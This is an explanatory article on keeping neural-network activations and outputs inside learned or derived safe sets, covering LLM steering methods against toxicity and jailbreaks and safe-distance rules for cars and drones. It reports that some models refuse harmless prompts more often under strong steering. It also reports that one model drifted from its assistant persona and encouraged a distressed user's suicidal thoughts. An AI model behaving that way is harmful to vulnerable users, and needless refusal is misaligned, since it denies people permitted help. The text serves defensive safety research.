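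## Can a trained language model's activations be kept in a safe region?

Adding a concept layer usually requires training a new network. Several research groups have instead kept the weights of trained language models fixed and learned admissible sets from the models' activations. While a model generates text, a small program checks the activation at one or more layers and moves it if it lies outside the set.

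Since the weights no longer change, the later layers can't learn to undo the constraint. Researchers also don't need to give the hidden values new meanings, because they look for a property that the model already represents. But the set may not capture that property, and even if it does, the later layers may not carry the property through to the text.

### Learning the boundary

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, its layers repeatedly update an activation of a few thousand numbers (4,096 in some models with 7 or 8 billion weights). To find an admissible set, researchers run the model on texts labeled, for example, "toxic" or "harmless", save the activations at some layer, and train a probe to predict the label from them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w·h of the activation h and compares it with a threshold b. If the probe predicts "toxic" for sums above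 b, the admissible set contains every h with w·h ≤ b.

Each token has its own activation, but the label usually describes a whole text. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train their probes on the last token's activation, because in these models only that activation can reflect the entire text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply an answer's label to every token in it. If a harmful answer begins with a polite sentence, the probe learns to classify that sentence's activations as unsafe too. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, also label every token, which gives them about 2.75 million labelled activations per model from attacks involving only 320 harmful behaviours.

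### The smallest correction

If w·h is larger than b, the program has to add a correction δ so that w·(h + δ) ≤ b. The correction should be as small as possible, because the activation contains other information the model needs to write a sensible sentence.

Any δ is the sum of a part parallel to w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles doesn't change w·h and only makes δ longer, so the shortest correction has the form δ = −t·w. The condition then becomes w·h − t·|w|² ≤ b, and the smallest t that satisfies it is (w·h − b)/|w|². If h is already in the set, no correction is needed. One formula covers both cases:

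δ = −max(0, w·h − b)·w / |w|².

If w = (3, 4), the threshold b = 5 and the activation h = (3, 1), then w·h = 13, which is 8 above the threshold. Since |w|² = 25, the correction is −(8/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28), and the corrected activation is (2.04, −0.28). Its weighted sum is 6.12 − 1.12 = 5, which equals the threshold. This correction is the nearest-point projection onto a set with a single flat side.

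Simpler steering methods add the same vector to every activation. Adding (−0.96, −1.28) every time would also move (0, 0), which is already in the set. It would leave (6, 2) outside the set, with a weighted sum of 18.

### What the correction guarantees

After the correction, the probe's score at that layer is within the limit. This is a hard constraint, but only on the probe's score.

Cheng and Amo Alonso prove a condition under which the guarantee extends to the text. Suppose a function scores the finished text, for example for toxicity. If the probe's score for every possible activation equals this function's score for the text that the later layers produce from it, then keeping the probe's score in a range keeps the text's score in the same range. The probe must therefore identify exactly which activations lead to acceptable text, including activations that no ordinary text produces.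 A correction can produce such an activation, and the probe was not trained on any like it. Cheng and Amo Alonso say that this condition rarely holds in practice.

In a transformer, the later layers use the activations of earlier tokens as well as those of the current token. If a method corrects activations only for the tokens the model writes, the prompt's uncorrected activations still influence the next word.

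### Constraints along a single direction

LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, gives each constrained layer its own linear probe and its own allowed range. The probe applies a sigmoid to the weighted sum, so its score lies between 0 and 1, and the set at that layer is

lowest allowed score ≤ sig(w·h) ≤ highest allowed score.

If the highest allowed toxicity score is 0.005, then w·h must be at most ln(0.005/0.995), or about −5.29. The formula above gives the correction with b = −5.29.

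Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, constraining roughly the last two thirds of the layers. They trained the toxicity and sentiment probes on texts that other classifiers had scored. In the middle layers, the probes classified toxicity correctly about 90 per cent of the time and sentiment just over 80 per cent of the time, and they nearly always distinguished English from Spanish. The models then continued ten-word openings, half of which had led to toxic or negative text without the constraint.

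Tightening the limit steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative continuations. Even the strictest limit did not eliminate them, although every corrected activation passed the probe. Steering from English to Spanish worked best. A separate classifier gave the continuations an average probability of being Spanish of 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma.

The choice of layers made a big difference in the Spanish test. When Cheng and Amo Alonso constrained only the last layer, the average probability was between 0.40 and 0.45 for the three models, even though the formula guarantees that the probe at that layer accepts every corrected activation. Evidently, a probe can detect the language from a direction that the model doesn't use to choose its words. Constraining every layer produced Spanish reliably but made some of the text less natural. Mistral's perplexity, which measures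 how poorly another language model predicts the text, was 41.8, compared with 11.8 when the first layers were unconstrained.

When the constraint was applied at the recommended layers, the text stayed about as natural as without it. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe the added delay as negligible, which is plausible. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the correction takes about 8,000 multiplications per layer, while a model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion per token.

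#### Activation capping

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a project that included researchers at Anthropic, constrains how strongly a chat model behaves like the helpful assistant it has learned to play. Chat models can slip into other characters. To find the direction that separates the assistant from these characters, the researchers asked three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer was fully in character.

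The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it acts as the ordinary assistant, minus its average activation when it fully plays other roles. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations along this axis, away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to take on other identities, and strong pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Capping sets a floor under the activation's component along this axis. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the floor, the set contains every h with v·h ≥ τ, and the corrected activation is

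h + max(0, τ − v·h)·v.

This is the earlier correction with the inequality reversed. For v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 2 and h = (1, 0.5), the component is 1, so the program adds (0.6, 0.8) and gets (1.6, 1.3), whose component is 2. The method needs one step per constrained layer, so it should add as little time as LiSeCo. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) gives the settings for Qwen3-32B. The cap applies to layers 46 to 53, and the floor is the 25th percentile of the components that Lu and colleagues measured on calibration texts. They chose that percentile for the best balance between safety and capability.

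Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced the rate of harmful or bizarre responses without degrading the models' capabilities. In one test conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama's activations gradually drifted away from the assistant's end of the axis, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Capping the activations mitigated this harmful behavior.

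The method guarantees only that one number per layer stays at or above the floor, and leaves the rest of the activation unconstrained. Even together, the directions that Lu and colleagues found for distinguishing characters accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The link between assistant-like activations and harmless answers has been observed in these models, but the method does not guarantee it.

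### Several constraints at once

Harmful text comes in many forms, and a single plane may not separate all of them from harmless text. The Safety Polytope, or SaP, of Chen and colleagues therefore has many flat sides. A linear layer followed by ReLU first turns the activation into 16,384 features f(h), and the set contains every h with

φₖ·f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every side k.

Training uses only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". It pushes safe examples inside every side of the region by a margin and pushes each unsafe example outside at least one side.

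The simple correction formula no longer applies, because ReLU comes between the activation and the constraints, and satisfying one constraint can violate another. SaP instead takes 100 gradient steps to reduce the sum of the violations and the distance from the original activation. Since this only penalizes violations, the corrected activation is not guaranteed to end up in the set.

Chen and colleagues tested SaP at layer 20 of three models against nine kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that try to make a model give harmful answers. They trained on the three kinds that worked best against each model. The average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent on Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 on Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 on Qwen2-1.5B. Nearly all the remaining successes on Qwen2 came from one attack that always worked, with or without SaP. The average over the other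 eight was 0.8 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, changed by at most 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Ministral with SaP often produced incoherent text under attack. Incoherent answers count as failed attacks, so part of the improvement on that model may be due to this incoherence.

They also trained an ordinary neural classifier of about the same size and used it in the same correction procedure. On Llama2 the classifier was more accurate than the polytope (97.3 per cent compared with 91.2), but 5.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 0.3 per cent against the polytope. A probe can be good at recognising unsafe activations without being useful for working out where to move them.

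#### Fewer sides, or cones

SaP's defence stopped improving at around 20 to 30 sides, and many sides rarely had an effect. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found that far fewer sides can be enough. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each activation into a long list of features, most of them zero, and can reconstruct the activation from that list. They then group the unsafe examples by their features and use the centre of each group as the starting direction for one side.

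When each of 14 categories of harm had its own set, sets with two sides were best in 12 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy there was mostly between 96 and 99 per cent, with misinformation lowest at 94.9. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the best sets that started from random directions had 5 to 25 sides. Using fewer sides sometimes reduced accuracy, as in the child abuse category, where it fell from 93.1 to 83.3 per cent.

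Uehara and colleagues also tried cones in place of flat sides. An activation is unsafe if its features lie inside a cone around a learned direction, and training adjusts the cone's width. The cone becomes a flat side when the angle between its axis and surface is 90 degrees. When training adjusted direction and width together from the start, the cones tended to open all the way. The researchers prevented this by training the direction first, then the width, and then both together. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, this three-step schedule was at least 93 per cent accurate in every category, while a two-step schedule was only 53.5 per cent accurate in its worst category.

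These tests cover only classification of texts similar to the training data. They don't show whether two sides or a cone would also work for correcting activations, and SaP's comparison with the ordinary classifier is a reason not to assume so.

#### Curved boundaries

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, uses small neural networks with curved boundaries. Each network computes a barrier value bₖ(h), which should be at least 0 for safe activations. The method combines the K barriers into one:

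B(h) = −(1/κ)·ln(exp(−κ·b₁(h)) + … + exp(−κ·b_K(h))).

B is never larger than the smallest barrier value, so B(h) ≥ 0 implies that every barrier is satisfied. B is slightly too strict near the edge of the safe region. With κ = 100 and two barriers that both equal 0.005, B is about −0.002, so the method treats a permitted activation as just outside the region.

The correction comes from control theory, where barrier functions keep moving systems such as robots within safe limits. BarrierSteer treats the change from the previous token's activation to the current one as a velocity u. If the current activation is outside the set, it finds the nearest velocity that satisfies

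g·u + α·B(h) ≥ 0,

where g is the gradient of B and α sets the strength. The corrected activation is the previous one plus this velocity. A formula gives the answer directly, so no solver is needed.

In the earlier example, the set requires w·h ≤ 5 with w = (3, 4), so let B(h) = 5 − w·h and α = 0.01. Suppose the current activation is (3, 1), with a weighted sum of 13. If the previous activation was (1, 0), with a sum of 3, the corrected one is about (1.79, −0.61), with a sum of 2.92, which is inside the set. If the previous activation was (3, 0), with a sum of 9, the corrected one is about (2.51, 0.35), with a sum of 8.92. This is still outside the set, because the method only cancels the latest outward movement and adds a small push inwards.

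Under the theorem of Tran and colleagues, an activation in the safe region stays there, and one outside moves closer, with its violation multiplied by at most e^−α at each step. For α = 0.01, that is a reduction of at least about 1 per cent. The theorem assumes that the jump between two tokens behaves like a short, smooth movement. The guarantee at the layer is therefore weaker than for LiSeCo or capping, which put the activation exactly at the edge of the region in one step.

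Tran and colleagues used different harmful behaviours for training and testing, and compared BarrierSteer with their own run of SaP. The table gives averages over nine kinds of attack. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the refusals are for harmless prompts that may sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds.

| Model | Correction | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
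|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 19.5% | 28.0% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| | SaP | 8.0% | 33.3% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.0% | 32.0% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 51.2% | 20.4% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| | SaP | 23.9% | 15.6% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.8% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | None | 6.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| | SaP | 6.9% | 38.7% | 46.6% | 20.9% |
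| | BarrierSteer | 1.3% | 43.4% | 46.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 23.9% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| | SaP | 5.4% | 29.5% | 55.7% | 12.6% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.7% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |

BarrierSteer prevents nearly all these attacks. The comparison with SaP is less certain, because 3.3 per cent of attacks on Ministral succeeded against SaP in its own paper, compared with 23.9 per cent in the BarrierSteer paper. The two papers used different training data and a slightly different mix of attacks.

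The drop in mathematics on Qwen2 is the largest loss in the table, but it may not come from the barriers. SaP and two methods with fixed steering directions gave almost the same score, and weakening BarrierSteer tenfold didn't help.

BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds per token to make a correction, compared with 191 for SaP. SaP still took 140 milliseconds when cut from 100 gradient steps to one, so the number of steps doesn't cause most of its delay.

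Designers can also train barriers separately and combine them later. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier on Qwen2 for each of 14 types of risk. Without correction, 22.8 per cent of answers were harmful. With a single barrier, the rate averaged 4.7 per cent, and with all 14 combined, it fell to 0.9 per cent. Replacing the barriers' neural networks with linear probes gave 2.9 per cent, so curved boundaries helped, but most of the reduction didn't depend on them.

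### Directions that carry several concepts

A correction changes everything that the model represents even partly along the same direction. In the first example, the correction moved (3, 1) to (2.04, −0.28). If the later layers read the strength of some medical topic from the second coordinate, the correction has unintentionally lowered that strength from 1 to −0.28. A property that they read as 4h₁ − 3h₂ would stay at 9, because its direction is at right angles to w.

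Chen and colleagues found such overlaps in SaP. When they trained the sides directly on the activations, one side responded strongly to eight of the 14 categories of harm. To reduce the overlap, they used the layer of 16,384 features, which they call a concept encoder, with a penalty that keeps most features near zero. The sides then specialised more. For example, one reacted mainly to kidnapping and another mainly to bullying, though the second also reacted to violent terms.

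The encoder also improved the defence in most cases. On Ministral, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from about 51.5 to 1.7 per cent. It did not help on Qwen2, and Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because that model's activations have fewer dimensions. They scaled the scores used as evidence for specialisation so that the best side for each category always gets 1. The scores therefore show how concentrated the information about a category is, but not how much of it any side has.

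### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate probe gives many false alarms when unsafe text is rare. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90 per cent of toxic texts and 90 per cent of harmless ones, and one text in 100 is toxic. Out of 10,000 texts, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990. A strict limit, such as 0.005, makes this worse because LiSeCo then also corrects activations that the probe scores as only slightly suspicious.

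The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. Chen and colleagues tried a version of SaP that refuses to answer whenever an activation leaves the polytope. Ministral's MMLU score dropped from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, so there must have been false alarms on more than half of the exam questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. When the program corrected the activation instead of refusing, the score was 63.3 per cent, because a small correction after a false alarm often leaves the answer intact.

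Larger corrections don't. Tran and colleagues varied BarrierSteer's strength on Qwen2:

| Strength α | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

In the example that started from (3, 0), α = 1 would bring the weighted sum down to 1, far below the limit of 5. Pushing activations this deep into the safe region evidently makes the model treat harmless questions as dangerous. Tran and colleagues reply that the operator can adjust α at any time without retraining, and choose a low value when refusing harmless questions is a bigger concern than attacks.

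### Unfamiliar inputs

A probe learns its boundary from particular texts. On other texts, the correction still brings the activation into the set, but the set may no longer correspond to the property. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested this by applying their English and Spanish probes, trained on news, travel texts and books, to other kinds of English text. The table shows the average probability that the continuation was Spanish.

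| Type of text | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese. A probe trained only on English and Spanish may well classify other Romance languages as Spanish, in which case these texts satisfied the constraint. Cheng and Amo Alonso say that every steering method that learns from data has this weakness, and advise training the probes on texts that represent the intended use. They also found that LiSeCo works less well when the prompt already has the unwanted property, and recommend it more for preventing that property than for removing it.

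Some sets also work on new cases. SaP reduced the success of attacks it had not trained on, and each of BarrierSteer's 14 barriers reduced harm, on average, in categories other than its own. But these tests used fixed lists of attacks, and people who search for ways around a constraint can often find them.

Activation capping has a similar problem with languages. Yoo and colleagues repeated the search for the Assistant Axis in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions from two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.97. The other languages' similarity to English ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili.

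The suitable floor also varies by language. In English, the model's normal state lies above the floor that Lu and colleagues chose, but in all 30 other languages the average normal state lies below it. A cap with the English settings would therefore change the model's ordinary behaviour in those languages, most of all in the ones with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how this would affect the answers. In a related test, they added a vector along the axis instead of capping. An axis from the matching language reduced harmful answers by at most about 2 percentage points more than the English one.

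The floor should probably be set separately for each language. The language would then be part of the constraint parameter s, and C(s) would have a separate direction and floor for each language. These are harder to find for the languages where they are most needed. In the languages with the least text on the web, only 38 per cent of the model's role-playing answers were fully in character, compared with 82 per cent in the best-resourced languages, so there are fewer usable examples for finding each direction.

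## What if the admissible set is wrong?

A constraint layer keeps the activation in C(s) whether or not C(s) is the right set. Suppose the radar in the braking example has locked on to a truck and reports 28 to 34 metres, but there is a motorcycle 20 metres ahead. The earlier layers may have correctly estimated 20 from the camera image, but φ raises the value to at least 28. If the later layers compute a deceleration of 84/v, the car brakes at no more than 3 m/s² when it should brake at 4.2. Inspecting the layer's value would not reveal the error, because it is a plausible distance.

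Here a faulty measurement produced an interval that excludes the right answer. An admissible set can also be wrong because it includes harmful values, or because its requirements contradict each other, so no value satisfies them all. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from constraining outputs rather than intermediate layers.

### When the set excludes the right answer

If the admissible set excludes the right answer, no constraint layer can do better than the admissible point nearest to it. Suppose the right answer is (4, 2) and the set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The smallest possible error is about 1.4, at (3, 1). A projection layer reaches that point if the earlier layers output (4, 2). For the same output, hard radial projection has an error of about 1.6, and soft-radial projection, with the values used earlier, has an error of about 2.3.

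A layer that mixes the corners of the admissible set has no rule for a set that excludes the true answer. The earlier layers produce only scores, so the result depends on what they learned from other sets. Brosowsky trained ConstraintNet only with sets that contain the true answer, then tested it on a portrait rotated by increasing angles. The constraint required both eyes to be above the nose. At 70 degrees the left eye was below the nose, and the network placed the eye slightly too high and the nose slightly too low. Brosowsky judges this to be about the smallest error that the constraint allowed.

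At 80 degrees, the predicted right eye also moved towards the face's axis of symmetry. Brosowsky attributes this to a lack of rotated faces in training, so the rotation may have caused the shift. This is a single portrait, so it shows that ConstraintNet can respond sensibly to a wrong constraint, but not that it usually does.

With clipping or projection, a program can at least compare the raw value with the corrected one. In the motorcycle example, this comparison would show that φ changed the distance by 8 metres, which suggests that the camera and the radar disagree. A layer that mixes corners produces no raw distance to compare.

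### A safe set for following another car

The vehicle-following experiments test sets that people derived from physical assumptions. The network outputs the acceleration the car should adopt, and C(s) is an interval whose lower and upper limits the program recomputes ten times a second.

In the thesis, Brosowsky derives the upper limit from a worst case in responsibility-sensitive safety, the formal model of safe distances mentioned at the start. The front car suddenly brakes at b_f = 8 m/s². The following car accelerates at a = 3 m/s² for a response time ρ of half a second, then brakes at b = 7 m/s². If their speeds are v_f and v, the smallest safe gap is the difference between their stopping distances, or zero if that is negative:

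safe gap = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f).

At 30 m/s, the following car needs 86.25 metres to stop and the front car needs 56.25, so the safe gap is 30 metres.

The original model demands full braking only once the gap is too small. Brosowsky extends it so that the limit tightens gradually. For a longer gap, the upper limit is the acceleration from which the car could still just avoid a crash by building up to full braking at a rate of 6 m/s³. When both cars travel at 30 m/s, this gives:

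| Gap | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 60 m | about 2 m/s² |
| 48 m | about 0 m/s² |
| 34.5 m | about −3.5 m/s² |
| 30 m or less | −7 m/s² |

The lower limit comes from an international standard for cruise control and is −3.5 m/s² at this speed. Below 34.5 metres, the upper limit is less than the lower limit, so the interval would be empty. Brosowsky handles this with an emergency rule that discards the lower limit and sets the acceleration to the upper one.

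#### Two versions of the experiment

Brosowsky and colleagues ran an earlier version for the 2021 paper. They predicted the front car's path and required that the following car be able to brake without coming too close, while staying within limits on jerk and deceleration. They describe their assumptions as more relaxed than the formal model's.

The networks in both versions learned by trial and error in a simulator for one million steps, which is almost 28 hours of driving. The reward favoured a gap of 2 seconds to the car ahead and a comfortable ride. The simulated traffic included stop-and-go driving and cars that changed lanes. After training, each network drove 100 episodes of up to five minutes.

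| Network | Episodes with a crash, 2021 | Tracking error, 2021 | Episodes with a crash, thesis | Time-gap error, thesis (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.7 ± 0.9% | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 7 ± 11% | 1.29 ± 0.49 |
| Output clipped afterwards | 0.0% | 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.52 ± 0.20 |
| Clipping as a layer | – | – | 0.0% | 0.82 ± 0.49 |
| ConstraintNet | 0.0% | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.52 ± 0.16 |

The 2021 tracking error is the average squared difference from the 2-second gap, so 1.1 means a typical error of about 1 second and 4.8 means about 2.2 seconds. The thesis instead averages the absolute difference.

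The 2021 difference in crashes is small. With six training runs per network, 0.7 per cent is about four crashes in 600 episodes. But the unconstrained network had a crash rate of 3.7 per cent at the point in training when it earned its highest reward, so a good reward did not ensure safe driving. In the thesis, a version trained without the comfort penalties almost stopped crashing.

In 2021, clipping seemed to make the car follow much less accurately, but in the thesis the network with clipped output did as well as ConstraintNet, although ConstraintNet learned faster and more steadily. One likely reason for the different results is that every network in the thesis received the limits as an input, while the unconstrained network in 2021 received only the sensor measurements.

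#### What the simulator left out

Brosowsky and colleagues note that rare collisions could still happen in the 2021 version when a car cut in closely. The thesis reports no collisions at any point in training. But in its simulator, each episode starts with more than the safe distance between the cars, and a new car appears only beyond that distance. The controller also knows the full state of both cars. So the zero crash rate confirms that the program implements the proof correctly, but it doesn't test the proof's assumptions.

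In real traffic, a car can cut in 15 metres ahead. At 30 m/s, the rule then requires full braking, which is the best available response but may not prevent a collision if the other car also brakes hard.

The assumed braking strengths can be wrong too. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g, about 9.8 m/s², but some on public roads probably can. If the front car brakes at 9.8 m/s² from 30 m/s, it stops in about 46 metres instead of 56, and the following car needs a gap of about 40 metres. A car whose driver-assistance network keeps exactly to the 30-metre rule would then hit it. If the front car brakes as expected but the following car's brakes are wet or worn and slow it at only 5 m/s², the following car needs a gap of about 58 metres.

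Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² behind a car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at only 1 m/s². Ignoring response time, their stopping distances are 56.25 and 50 metres, so the formula permits a following distance of 6.25 metres. But at that distance, the rear car would hit the front car before either stopped. Brosowsky's derivation excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder than the one behind, which isn't always true.

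Koopman and colleagues warn that hardly anyone would want to use a car that always assumes the worst brakes and the slipperiest road, because a safe distance on an icy hill is absurdly long on a flat, dry road. They propose dividing driving conditions into small regions and proving safety separately in each. The car then has to recognise which region it is in. In ConstraintNet's notation, the region becomes part of s. If the car mistakes ice for dry road, it will keep a distance that was proved safe only for dry road.

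### When the measurements are wrong

Even if the formula and its assumptions are right, the program needs correct speeds and distances. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, lists errors in measuring position and recognising objects among the problems that can make its safety conditions unreliable. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, but the sensor reads 34.5. The upper limit on acceleration becomes −3.5 m/s² instead of −7, which allows the network to brake only half as hard as the proof requires.

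*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how to measure the effect of such errors by comparing the safe actions computed from what the car perceives with those computed from a more reliable reference. In the example, every acceleration above −7 and up to −3.5 m/s² is in the first set but not the second. A distance error matters much less when the car ahead is far away, because both sets then permit nearly every action the following car would take.

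The review also describes a remedy by Salay and colleagues. If the car has only a range for the gap, an action counts as safe only if it is safe for every gap in that range. With a reading of 34.5 metres and a possible error of 4.5 metres, the program must use the limit for 30 metres. This restores the guarantee as long as the range is right, but the car has to keep a longer distance. When several quantities are uncertain, there may be no action that is safe for every combination of their possible values.

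Salay and colleagues use the car's confidence in what it perceives as a lower bound on the probability that its action is safe, which requires that confidence to be reliable. Koopman and colleagues add that any finite series of readings has some small probability of being badly wrong, so a proof that relies on sensors can never be perfect.

Missing an object is worse than misjudging its distance, because the program can't calculate a limit for an object it hasn't detected. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) warns that failed detections can severely impair the safety of a robot's control system. The paper gives a high-probability bound on how often the robot will travel safely, taking such failures into account. Repeated observations help, but they help less when they are correlated. For example, a camera that misses a glass door in one frame may well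 miss it in the next.

### When the constraints contradict each other

Suppose a radar limits the hidden distance to between 28 and 34 metres and a rule based on the camera limits it to between 36 and 40. Together they require a distance of at least 36 and at most 34, which is impossible. Each kind of constraint layer reacts differently:

- The sigmoid formula becomes 36 + (34 − 36)·sig(z). It returns a number between 34 and 36, which neither source permits.
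- Clipping returns 34 for every input if it applies the upper limit last, and 36 if it applies the lower limit last.
- Mixing corners cannot represent an empty set at all, because any list of corners describes at least one point.
- CAffNet, which tries combinations of constraints, rejects every candidate and has nothing left to return.
- Projection has no nearest permitted point to find, so the result depends on the software.

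Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, found that one widely used solver layer returned a value that violated such constraints and gave no warning, while another program reported that no solution existed. The silent violation is more dangerous than the reported failure because the designer chose the layer to prevent violations. They also point out that a fixed emergency action won't always work, because the safest action depends on the situation. For example, a sudden stop that is right at a junction may be dangerous on a motorway.

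Constraints often contradict each other in robotics. *Elastic ODYN* (Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to inaccurate models, outside disturbances and conflicting tasks. A network that computes its own constraints can also produce contradictory ones during training, before it has learned to make them compatible. Training can then fail, because the usual derivatives of solver layers, including those of Amos and Kolter, assume that a solution exists.

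Papatheodorou and colleagues let the layer violate constraints at a price. For the contradictory distances, it would choose the y that minimises

½(y − z)² + [(36 − y)² + (y − 34)²] / (2γ),

where a smaller γ makes violations more expensive. (This form applies between 34 and 36, where y violates both limits.) With a raw value z of 50 and γ = 0.01, the result is about 35.07. The derivative with respect to z is about 0.005, which is small but well defined, so training can continue.

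However, like the training penalty described earlier, this makes the constraint soft even when there is no contradiction. The program therefore lets designers keep some constraints hard and relax only the others, such as a limit on jerk but not one that prevents collisions. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) avoids this softening with a penalty that, if strong enough, gives the relaxed problem exactly the same solution as the original whenever the original has one.

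A compromise such as 35 metres keeps the network running, but it isn't evidence that the car ahead is 35 metres away. At least one of the two sources must be wrong, and a braking system would be safer using the shorter distance. The system would also need to report the contradiction, because the later layers receive only an ordinary number.

### When the network predicts its own set

So far, s has come from outside the network. In the Porsche patent mentioned at the start (US 12,423,554), additional trained layers compute s from the same input. In its driving example, s describes the region where the car can drive, and φ keeps the planned path inside that region. The network returns both the region and the path, and the patent calls the result a "consistent solution".

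This design's consistency is useful because it cannot mark a wall as undrivable and still plan a path through it, as two separate networks might. But if the additional layers fail to detect the wall, the predicted region includes it, and a path through the wall satisfies the constraint. The patent itself says that the method avoids collisions with other vehicles that are present and detected.

The two outputs also agree by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right. If the region came from an independent source, such as a laser scanner, an error in the camera network could at least show up as a disagreement.

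Brosowsky describes two ways for the network to learn s. If people have labelled the correct regions, training can compare s with those labels. Otherwise, s is a hidden value that training adjusts only to improve the final output, and φ must be differentiable in s as well as in z. But many sets can lead to the same output. If the right answer is 100, the network can predict the interval 0 to 200 and place the output halfway along it, or predict 50 to 250 and place it a quarter of the way along. The training error is zero in both cases, so the interval may mislead a person who reads it as the network's estimate of what is safe.

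The patent also suggests adding a small random vector to s to make the predictions robust to differently shaped regions. The output then lies in the shifted set but may fall outside the predicted one. If the predicted interval is 4 to 10 and the noise moves it to 4.5 to 10.5, the network can return 10.2. To keep the two outputs consistent in use, a designer would have to switch off the noise or report the shifted interval.

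Brosowsky did not test this extension either, so the thesis has no measurements of how accurate such sets are or how often their errors cause harm.

### Checking a set of hidden points

If the input is uncertain, a single activation can't represent everything that might be true, so Wu, Xie and colleagues check a set of possible activations in *From Points to Sets* (2026). They test this on a simulated drone that must carry a hanging load through a gate 1.2 metres wide and high. An encoder network compresses 16 measurements, including the drone's position and the angle of the load, into eight hidden numbers. Three linear functions of these numbers estimate whether the drone and its load have enough vertical clearance, whether they have enough sideways clearance, and whether the load is swinging too strongly. For each function, a value of at least 0 counts as safe.

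A controller looks for the smallest change to the planned acceleration that should keep the three values safe. It uses barrier functions, as BarrierSteer does for language models, instead of a constraint layer in the encoder. The question is where to evaluate the barrier functions.

Suppose a system has two hidden numbers, v₁ and v₂, and the safety function is 3v₁ + 4v₂ − 5. At the estimated point (1, 0.6) its value is 0.4, so the point counts as safe. But if v₁ could be off by 0.1 and v₂ by 0.05, the value could be as low as 0.4 − (3·0.1 + 4·0.05) = −0.1, which is unsafe.

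Wu and colleagues start with a range for each measurement and follow the ranges through the encoder. They represent the set of possible values as a zonotope, which is a centre point plus a list of directions in which the point can move by up to a fixed amount. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly. They approximate the curved functions between the linear layers with straight lines and enlarge the zonotope enough to cover the error. The final set therefore contains every activation that the measurement ranges allow, and some that they don't.

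They compared three controllers by flying each through the same five scenarios. One used this method, one checked only the estimated point, and one checked the point but required a fixed safety margin of 0.031.

| What the controller checks | Passages without a collision |
|---|---|
| Set of possible points | 5 of 5 |
| Estimated point only | 1 of 5 |
| Estimated point with a fixed margin | 2 of 5 |

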